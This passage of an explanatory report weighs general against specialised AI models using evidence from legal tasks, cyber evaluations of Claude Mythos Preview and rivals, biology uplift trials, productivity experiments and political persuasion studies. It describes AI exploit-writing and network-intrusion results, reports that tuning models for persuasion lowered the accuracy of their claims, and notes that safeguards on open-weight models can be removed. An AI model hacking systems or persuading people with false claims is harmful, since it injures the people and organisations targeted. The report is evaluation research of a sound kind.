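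Cost limits favour specialised models most when mistakes do little harm. In the June legal test, using Opus 4.7 as an adviser cost $284 more than the fine-tuned Kimi and finished three more tasks, or about $95 per extra task. A law firm would pay that if a finished task saves an hour of a lawyer's time, but a fund that sorts millions of news articles would not pay $95 to classify one more correctly. The price advantage can also disappear. On Vals AI's November list, the model Muse Ember passed 25% of legal tasks at 12 cents each, while Tenet had cost $5.92 per task.

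Unfamiliar tasks favour general models, since nobody can train a specialist for a task that hasn't come up yet. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels in small game-like environments, where a player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The Brazilian audit suggests a limit, though. The agent missed more than half of the familiar errors that appeared in new wording, which is a mild form of novelty.

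All of these conditions change over time. Specialised systems lose some of their advantage in fields that work with images or measurements as general models learn to handle such data. Developers of specialised systems can also move to newer base models, as Harvey did when it replaced Kimi K2.6 with Kimi K3, but they have to pay for the training again each time.

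## Tests of hacking and biological capabilities

Researchers can compare general and specialised systems at hacking, as employers compare them at law or finance. The biggest dispute so far concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a general language model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could repair important software before models with similar skills became widely available. Critics doubt that the model's hacking skill came from general capability, or that defenders need such a model.

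A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a program that uses it. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits are different skills. An attacker needs both, but a defender can often manage with the ability to find vulnerabilities and repair them.

### Where the hacking skill came from

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model, turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning.

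The Anthropic team writes that it "did not explicitly train" the model to do this. It attributes the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and says the same improvements help a model both repair flaws and exploit them. If so, hacking fits the "deep" world, in which a developer can't make a model better at programming without also making it better at hacking.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, suspects that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview with reinforcement learning on security tasks. Hacking suits this method very well, because checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one, and there is plenty of free software online to practise on. Anthropic also already had suitable tests, since it measures its models' hacking skill in safety audits. Millidge points out that Mythos Preview improved enormously at security, substantially at software engineering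 and less at most other things. In his experience, a sudden jump in one skill usually comes from training aimed at that skill. He calls his theory highly speculative and says he has no inside information.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Millidge thinks a model needs good programming skills before security training can work, because without them it would succeed too rarely to learn from its successes. Anthropic's word "explicitly" also allows for training that improves hacking indirectly. Training a model to find and fix bugs in large programs is ordinary coding practice, but it also exercises many of the skills a hacker uses.

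One way to weigh these results is to compare the jump in hacking with the jump in general capability. Anthropic's estimate, from its own version of the ECI and quoted in the discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two*, puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead of the trend. In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a similar index built from about 15 security benchmarks puts the model seven months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Because that interval includes five months, the security jump may have been no larger than the general one.

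This supports Anthropic's account only modestly. The two trends cover different sets of models, and a general index that includes many coding tests would also rise if Anthropic had concentrated on code. Training a second copy of the model without any security tasks would be a decisive test, but only Anthropic could run it, and it would be very expensive.

### Results from outside evaluators

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve hidden text, and on cyber ranges, in which it has to attack a simulated network of many computers. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish The Last Ones, a range that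 simulates a 32-step attack on a company network and would take a person about 20 hours. It finished the range in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

A later version of Mythos Preview finished the same range six times in ten. It also finished a second range, based on an industrial site, three times in ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another general model, finished the first range three times in ten (AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Some of the scepticism about Mythos arose because evaluators had compared GPT-5.5 with the earlier version of Mythos, which performed about as well as GPT-5.5.

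AISI also estimates leading models' time horizons on security tasks at an 80% success rate. These doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 until Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI calculates from METR's data that time horizons in software engineering doubled every 4.2 months over much the same period. The similar rates could have a shared cause, though developers could also have been funding improvements in both skills.

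Jumps in scores on the ranges exaggerate the underlying progress, as they do on Harvey's legal benchmark, because one failure makes the whole attempt fail. By the same formula, raising the success rate on each of 32 steps from 90% to 98% raises the success rate of the whole attack from about 3% to 52%. Real models can retry a failed step, so the formula overstates the effect, but the effect still weakens Millidge's argument that a sudden jump is a sign of targeted training, because a modest general improvement could also produce one.

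In the autumn, the gap in hacking ability between models may again have been much larger than the gap in their overall scores. Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest range, has stronger security and no attack route planted by its designers. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6 Astra's overall score on the ECI is only 4 points higher than Sol's.

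None of these ranges closely resembles a well-defended company's network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. A real company might stop an attacker who set off alarms in less time than that.

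### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI's review separates the two skills that Anthropic's announcement had combined. The evidence for a large advance in writing exploits is strong. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Mythos Preview achieved full control with 21 of them. No other model did so with the same harness. The only other successful entry on the public ranking achieved full control with two flaws, using a proprietary harness. The team works for Anthropic, but outside academics built the benchmark and checked the results.

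The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above its 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages in this area were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

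General capability therefore seems to have mattered more for exploits than for discovery. One reason is that discovery is a search, so many runs of a cheaper, weaker model can replace one run of a stronger model. Suppose a strong model has a 50% chance of finding a flaw in one run and a weak model has a 5% chance. Fourteen runs of the weak model would find it 51% of the time. If the weak model's chance is 0.1%, it needs 693 runs to reach 50%, and if the flaw is entirely beyond its ability, more runs won't help.

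### AISLE's test of small models

The strongest challenge to Anthropic came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small or cheap models. All eight detected the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, the centrepiece of Anthropic's announcement. The smallest model uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Fort concluded that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model", meaning that a company's lasting advantage lies in its harness and security expertise.

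A subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, was much harder. Only one of the eight models fully explained it. Fort also showed more than 25 models a piece of harmless code that looks like a textbook vulnerability, and several small models did better than much larger ones. Later, after a reader objected that one of the models still reported the FreeBSD flaw in code that programmers had already repaired, AISLE ran six models three times each on both versions. Five of those six have results on every test:

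| Model | Flawed FreeBSD code: correct runs | Repaired FreeBSD code: correct runs | OpenBSD flaw | Harmless code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Fully explained | Wrong |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Partly explained | Right |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Missed | Right |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Missed | Right |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Missed | Right |

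Fort calls this a jagged frontier, with no stable best model for security. If he is right, an overall score would be a poor guide to hacking skill. But each column is a single question, so the results are noisy. In the earlier analysis of ten models on 23 security tasks, one dimension explained 95% of the variance, which suggests that using more tasks makes the ranking much steadier.

The false alarms are a bigger problem. Including the sixth model, AISLE's models wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on repaired code. In a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them vulnerable, a model that caught all ten but also flagged two-thirds of the sound functions would produce 6,660 false reports, so only about one report in 667 would be real. If its false alarm rate were 1%, about one in 11 would be. The false alarm rate on ordinary code is probably well below two-thirds, since repaired code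 looks a lot like the flawed code it replaced. Still, a model that flagged all code as flawed would also have scored eight out of eight on the FreeBSD test.

Critics also object that AISLE had already done the hardest part. Mythos Preview searched whole projects with an instruction that amounted to "find a vulnerability", while AISLE gave its models the relevant function, an explanation of what it did and, for the OpenBSD flaw, a hint about what to consider. The security company Semgrep ran an intermediate test, giving Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and several open-weight models the files that contained the two flaws and tools for examining them, but no hints. None correctly identified either flaw, and they still mostly failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function.

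Fort acknowledges some of this. He writes that the experiments don't show small models discovering and exploiting the flaw by themselves, and that a tool with so many false alarms needs a good system around it. He notes that Anthropic used such a system. It ranked files by how likely they were to contain flaws, ran many copies of the model in parallel and had another copy check the reports.

Carlini and colleagues describe the harness as simple and had used it with earlier models. The harness stayed roughly the same while the number of working Firefox exploits rose from two to 181, so the model is the most likely cause of the increase.

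### AISLE's record in the field

AISLE's better evidence is what its own system has found in real software. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort attributes to AISLE 20 of the 23 vulnerabilities disclosed in three consecutive security releases of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. For the April 2026 release, the public record credits AISLE with five flaws and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. AISLE also found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished its work there, which made the public count three each. The projects' maintainers confirmed all of these flaws, so the findings don't depend on AISLE's word.

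These counts address the objection about isolated code, because the system had to search entire projects. They are less useful for ranking AISLE against Mythos Preview, because nobody knows how much time or money either company spent on each project, and Fort chose which projects to compare. Anthropic also couldn't disclose more than 99% of the flaws it had found when it published its results, because developers hadn't patched them yet.

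They also don't show that a specialised model beats a general one. AISLE's system uses a range of models, which at times have included Anthropic's, and the specialised part is mostly the harness. Fort grants that Mythos is almost certainly much more powerful in general and doesn't claim to match it at writing exploits. He argues that defenders seldom need exploits, because they can repair each flaw they find.

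Both companies have money at stake. AISLE would lose business if customers believed they needed one particular frontier model, and Anthropic sells frontier models. Still, the field record makes it hard to believe that finding flaws required Mythos Preview. The danger from attackers isn't much lower as a result, because an attacker who can find flaws cheaply still benefits from a model that can exploit them.

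### Microsoft's small security model

In July 2026 Microsoft introduced MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a specialised model that uses 5 billion parameters at a time. It works inside MDASH, a harness with more than 100 agents that find, confirm and repair vulnerabilities. Suleyman and Gallot (2026) state in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* that the model can handle up to 90% of the tasks and that the harness sends the hardest 10% to GPT-5.4, a general reasoning model. The combination costs half as much as Microsoft's previous best setup.

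Microsoft's system scored 95.95% on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether systems can reproduce more than 1,500 known flaws. The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* put this 12 points above Mythos. But in August Microsoft clarified that the score counted any crash the system caused, including crashes from flaws other than the one being tested. On two stricter measures, the system scored 90.4% and 86.3%. The rival models in Microsoft's chart scored between 83.2% and 85.6%. Epoch AI notes that frontier models also cause a crash more than 95% of the time when any crash counts, and regards the benchmark as essentially saturated. Most of the 12-point lead therefore seems to come from the scoring.

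Microsoft's comparison with its own earlier system is more informative. Microsoft's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* (2026) reports that MDASH scored 88.4% before the new model replaced 80% of the models in it. Specialised training apparently made the system cheaper and better at this kind of work. On its own, however, the small model scored zero on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 flaws. Mythos Preview wrote 157 working exploits on the same benchmark that used the intended flaw. Some of the small model's failures may have been refusals, because Microsoft had trained it to avoid offensive tasks before testing it.

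The choice of training data for the model also fits what Anthropic and Millidge believe about programming. According to Microsoft's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Data Card*, the company chose data to build strong software engineering skills first and add the security specialisation afterwards.

### How quickly the skill spreads

Millidge concluded that if targeted training produced the skill, as his theory held, other laboratories and the open-source community could reproduce it without a model as large as Mythos Preview, probably within a year. Anthropic started from the opposite premise but made a similar forecast, expecting models at that level to be widely available within six to 12 months of May 2026.

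In July this still looked some way off. Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, scored 32.2% overall in a joint British and American assessment, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Its successor, K3.1 Pro, closed much of the gap. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found the two models about equal on three new ranges, although neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic released Mythos 5, a modest improvement on Mythos Preview, in June. Kimi's developer released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November.

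Both forecasts have therefore held up well, and we can't tell from the result which premise was right. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a very large general model, so it doesn't show that a small model can become dangerous at hacking through security training alone. But it trails the leading closed models by a wide margin on the Artificial Analysis index, so a model can be months behind in general capability and still have skills that seemed alarming in the spring. People can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and its developer can't recall it.

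### What chatbots know about biology

In the earlier example of a biological attack, the beginner gained more from a general assistant and the expert gained more from a specialised model. In practice, the general assistants are chatbots, which can explain methods and interpret a failed experiment in ordinary language. The specialised models are biological design tools, which predict or design proteins, genes or whole genomes. Their output is of little use to someone who can't judge it or make it in a laboratory.

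By 2025 chatbots had become very good at answering written questions about laboratory work. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology that are hard to answer from a web search. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts. A high score shows that a model can give good advice, but not that a beginner could carry it out, which laboratory trials with novices test directly.

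Developers have acted on such results. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company had definitive evidence that its model would give such help.

Mythos Preview's biology results were less striking than its hacking results. Anthropic uses two thresholds, a lower one for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new and more destructive kinds. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the model's system card, reports that the model had probably crossed the lower threshold, because it gave specific information that saved experts time. It had not crossed the higher one. The model lacked original scientific reasoning, made overly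 complicated plans and judged feasibility poorly. Experts gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4 for how much it helped.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AGI, argued that Mythos Preview was no better at biology than the previous model and that Anthropic had tuned it to particular things. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *Claude Mythos #3*, replies that a model can be substantially closer to AGI without scoring higher on every test. Marcus's point counts against the idea that abilities are purely "deep", but it is compatible with the moderate transfer in the training experiments, since hacking is much closer to ordinary programming than biology is.

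### Biological design tools

The specialised tools are harder to evaluate, because the only conclusive test of a design is to make it. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) did this safely with viruses that infect only bacteria. They used versions of Evo, the family of DNA models that includes Evo 2, to design complete genomes, and 16 of roughly 300 designs produced working viruses. No general chatbot had done anything comparable, but the work also required a skilled team to adapt the models, filter the designs, build the genomes and test them.

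Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data, and the model performed poorly on them as a result. This safeguard is possible because a specialised model learns from a well-defined collection of data. A general chatbot learns biology from millions of textbooks, papers and web pages, so it is much harder to remove a dangerous part without damaging the rest. The safeguard's weakness is that Evo 2 is open-weight, so other people can train it further.

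The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, which found that only 3% had any safeguard. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (2025) assessed 57 leading tools in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* and put 13 in the category that most needs action. These ratings are expert judgements about potential misuse, so they can't establish how much any tool would add to what a skilled team could already do.

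*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested the software that companies selling synthetic DNA use to check orders for dangerous sequences. Some of this software often missed AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. After its suppliers updated it, the software caught an average of 97% of the versions most likely to still work. The study took place entirely on computers, and nobody knows how many of the redesigned proteins would have been harmful.

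### General agents that operate the tools

The division between chatbots for beginners and design tools for experts holds only while people have to operate the tools. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (Swanson, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a team of agents based on GPT-4o designed small proteins to attach to the virus that causes COVID-19. The agents chose three specialised programs, including a version of AlphaFold, and wrote the code to connect them. Two of their 92 designs bound better to recent variants and still bound to the original virus. Human scientists set the goal, gave occasional guidance and did all the laboratory work.

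GPT-4o planned the project, which AlphaFold couldn't have done, but it couldn't have predicted those protein structures by itself. Microsoft's MDASH divides the work differently, using a specialised model for routine tasks and a general one for the hardest cases. In both systems, the general model handles what the specialised parts can't.

The earlier invented example of a five-step attack illustrates what this could mean for misuse. A beginner succeeded 0.14% of the time with the specialised model and 3.1% with the general assistant. If the assistant can also run the specialised model, the beginner has a 90% chance at the design step and a 50% chance at each of the other four steps, or 5.6% overall. The expert stays at 59%, because the expert could already use the tool. An agent that operates design tools therefore gives some of their benefit to people who could never have used them, though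 it can't do the physical steps for them.

Evaluations of a chatbot without tools, or of a design tool used by experts, will miss this effect. Evaluators could measure it by giving weaker and stronger general models the same design tools and the same harmless problem, then having a laboratory make the resulting designs. GPT-4o was already an old model when the Virtual Lab study appeared in 2025. If the models of late 2026 produced far more working designs with the same tools, general capability would be adding to the danger of specialised tools that hadn't changed.

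## Experiments with people using or talking to weaker and stronger models

A model's test score doesn't measure how well people do when they use the model. Experimenters can measure this by randomly giving some people a weak model and others a strong one, then comparing the results. Random assignment should make the groups about equally skilled and motivated, so any reliable difference between them comes from the models.

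Many AI experiments compare people who have a model with people who have none. This measures uplift but can't show whether a better model would have added more.

### Translators

For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators to turn English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each worked with one of 13 language models or with none, and could earn a bonus for high grades from professional graders. A task took about ten minutes without AI and just under seven with it.

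Merali then compared the 13 models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them and a rough stand-in for general capability. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the time by 12.3%, raised the grade by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale and raised earnings per minute by 16.1%.

How much a stronger model helped depended heavily on the translators' own skill. Everyone had first translated a text without AI. Ten times more compute cut the time taken by 21.1% for the half who were slower on that text, and by 4.9% for the faster half. A better model partly made up for being a slow translator, so an agency that employs only fast translators has much less reason to pay for one.

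### Consultants, analysts and managers

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) describes a similar experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, whose tasks took 26 minutes on average. Having any of the 13 models raised basic earnings per minute by 81%. The differences between models were smaller. Task time fell by about 8% for each year later a model was released, and by about 6% for each tenfold increase in compute.

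The 6% estimate is weak because, even if compute made no difference, chance would produce an effect at least that large about 31% of the time. Merali's conclusion that compute supplied 56% of the yearly gain and better algorithms the other 44% depends on this estimate. The 8% estimate is statistically firmer but may be too high. Merali treated the workers without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so some of the apparent benefit of newer models could come from having any model at all.

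Gains were smaller on tasks that needed several steps and outside tools, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Time fell by 10.7% per model-year on analysis and writing tasks but by 4.8% on these multistep tasks, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. But participants had only a text chat window with very limited tools, so they had to carry out most of the steps themselves whichever model they used. The result is therefore poor evidence about agents that can operate a spreadsheet themselves.

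The most surprising finding is that using a stronger model didn't improve the quality of people's answers on the analysis and writing tasks. People averaged about 4.3 out of 7 with either a weak or a strong model, and 3.5 when working alone. Merali also had graders mark answers that the models produced alone. Those grades rose by about half a point with each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged more than 6.

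Merali infers that people improve a weak model's draft but make a strong model's draft worse. The participants had good reason to avoid making a draft worse, because a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay. They may not have been able to tell that the draft was better than their own version, or they may never have seen such a good draft because they told the model less about the task than the researchers did. The first problem would get worse as models improve, while a more capable model might solve the second by asking for the missing details.

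The translators' grades rose with better models, so the flat result doesn't apply to all kinds of work. Translators may find it easier to recognise good work because they can check each sentence against the original text, which a consultant's report doesn't have.

Teaching people to think more carefully may help too. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* describes an experiment with more than 1,000 students in which access to ChatGPT and training in causal reasoning improved students' work in complementary ways. The experiment varied access and training rather than model strength, so it can't show whether a stronger model would make the training less useful.

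Merali uses the results to forecast how much language models will add to American productivity over ten years:

0.199 × 0.57 × 1.751 ≈ 20%

The first number is the share of tasks that AI can affect, and the second is labour's share of costs. The third is the average gain on those tasks over the decade, assuming that better models keep cutting the time they take by 8% a year. If models stopped improving now, the third number would be 0.813 and the total about 9%, so more than half of the forecast comes from future models. If the time fell by only 4.8% a year, as it did on the tasks with tools, the total would be about 15%. The forecast and both alternatives leave out the bottlenecks that limit how much faster office work adds to the economy.

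### Agents that bargain without supervision

In Merali's experiments, a person used the model's output to produce the final result. Anthropic's *Project Deal* instead describes a market in which Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings in the company's chat software, and the owners had no say once trading began. According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, 69 employees took part and the deals were worth more than $4,000.

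Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The Opus agents completed about two more deals on average than the Haiku agents. The Decoder reports that they also got better terms, and that the people with Haiku agents didn't notice their disadvantage.

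This was a small experiment among one company's staff, involving goods as minor as a bag of ping-pong balls. Still, people whose agents used the stronger model benefited, perhaps because they could not edit their agents' offers. If so, differences in general capability will matter more as people hand over whole tasks. People with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage, which suggests that customer satisfaction would be a poor measure of those differences.

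### Political persuasion

People don't need any skill at using AI for a model to try to persuade them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the model's position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

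Models trained with ten times more compute were 1.59 points more persuasive. Changes developers made after the main training could have a larger effect. OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points and its March 2025 version by 11.8, although the two were thought to be the same size. In a direct comparison, the difference was 3.5 points, about what the trend would predict from 160 times more training compute. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger.

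Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. Their most successful method used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies change minds. At each turn, the first model wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The table shows how this and other changes affected persuasion and the share of a model's factual claims that were accurate.

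| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model, added to open-weight models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 (newer GPT-4o) |
| Personal information about the listener | +0.4 | Not reported |

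The most persuasive models made the most factual claims. When told to rely on information, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

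They conclude that persuasive power will come more from later training and prompting than from larger models. This fairly describes the differences among leading models, but it understates the role of general capability in three ways.

First, among the models that the group had trained for conversation in exactly the same way, the largest used about 5,000 times as much compute as the smallest. The trend for those models implies a difference of about 6.8 points between those two, nearly twice the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. As in the earlier example of usefulness, a cause can explain most of the difference across a wide range of models but little of the difference among the leading ones.

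The update to GPT-4o was also OpenAI's retraining of a general product, and nobody outside the company knows exactly what it changed. It may have made the model better at many things besides persuasion, so "later training" isn't the same as specialised training.

The best evidence for specialised persuaders involved a general model. The reward model raised the small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o, but the reward model was itself a fine-tuned GPT-4o. Someone with only a laptop would have to build the reward model from a weaker model, and the experiment didn't test how well that works. The reward model added only about 0.6 points to models that had already had their developers' full training, so specialised training mostly helped the weaker models.

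These effects also come from unusual conditions, since participants were paid and few people may choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot outside a survey. When researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

### Novices at a computer

Written tests and practical results differ most in biology. By 2025, leading models answered practical virology questions better than most experts, so several groups tested whether beginners could use that knowledge.

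Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to several models answered more than 17% correctly, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. The often-quoted figure of 4.16 is the ratio of the odds, not of the percentages. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken, including the Virology Capabilities Test, on which the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%.

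The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with models scored 25%. As in Merali's similar result with consultants, users failed to get the model's best output or to recognise it when they got it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a laboratory procedure, compared with a group that had only the internet.

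### Novices in a laboratory

Carrying out a plan is harder than writing one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, run for the research organisation Active Site. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked on tasks that mimic the steps of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual filters on dangerous topics.

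Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. People with AI got further through the intermediate steps, and more of them succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), though that gap narrowly missed statistical significance.

The trial can't rule out a substantial benefit, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

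Small gains on each step can multiply into a large gain overall. In the earlier hypothetical five-step attack, a general assistant made a beginner 2.5 times as likely to succeed at each step, and about a hundred times as likely to succeed at the whole attack. A gain of 2.5 times per step is close to the top of the trial's range. At 1.4 times per step, an attack with five independent steps would be about five times as likely to succeed. At 0.74 times, AI would make the attack less likely to succeed. The trial therefore makes the example look pessimistic but doesn't refute it.

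Smaller studies suggest that AI is somewhat more useful, which makes their results more worrying. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten beginners at Los Alamos National Laboratory a harmless task with bacteria. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt the totals were four and three, though experts had helped those who got stuck. The UK AI Security Institute says that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. However, more motivated participants might both use the model more and succeed more often, and Hong and colleagues found no reliable link between heavy use and success at growing cells.

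### Missing skill or bad advice

The obvious explanation for the gap between written tests and the laboratory is that some skills can't be learned from text. If so, a more capable chatbot wouldn't help beginners much, because they lack manual and visual skills. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and those with AI became somewhat less confident in it between the second week and the eighth.

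*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026), a later analysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, attributes more of the failure to the models. One task began with a decision about which materials to combine and how, which people could make entirely at a computer. Only 29 people with AI began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, so the success rate of the practical part was as high as 41%. The original analysis had suggested a rate of 21%, with 56 people getting the materials right and only 12 of them then succeeding, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones.

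If all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed correct advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. This estimate is optimistic, because people who found the right plan may also have been better than the rest at laboratory work. It also covers only one task, and success at that task wouldn't by itself get anyone through the others.

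Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. If so, general capability can replace some of the user's skill, as it did for the slower translators. Specialised training of models might do the same, and Hong and colleagues point to newer systems built for biology that make fewer such errors. Users would still need practice with real equipment in either case.

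How much this matters depends on whether a new trial would find a much larger effect. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the study found a fivefold uplift.

Trials are slow compared with the pace of model releases. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, but the results came out in February 2026, after the AI companies had released newer models. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one procedure.

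Merali and Hackenburg randomly assigned people to weaker and stronger models, but these laboratory trials only compared AI with no AI, so they can't separate the model's general capability from the user's skill at using it. A trial could separate the two by giving some beginners a mid-2025 model and others a late-2026 one for the same harmless tasks, and training half of each group to use it well. If the newer model helped mainly the people without that training, it would be making up for their lack of skill at using AI. If neither the newer model nor the training helped, the obstacle would more likely be the laboratory work itself.

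## What prices, revenue and output figures show

Businesses' spending on the AI models they choose is messier evidence than a randomised trial, because price, reputation and habit also affect it, but it comes from a large amount of real work. If general capability matters to buyers, models with higher overall scores should win more business, and customers should switch when a better one appears.

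### What buyers pay for

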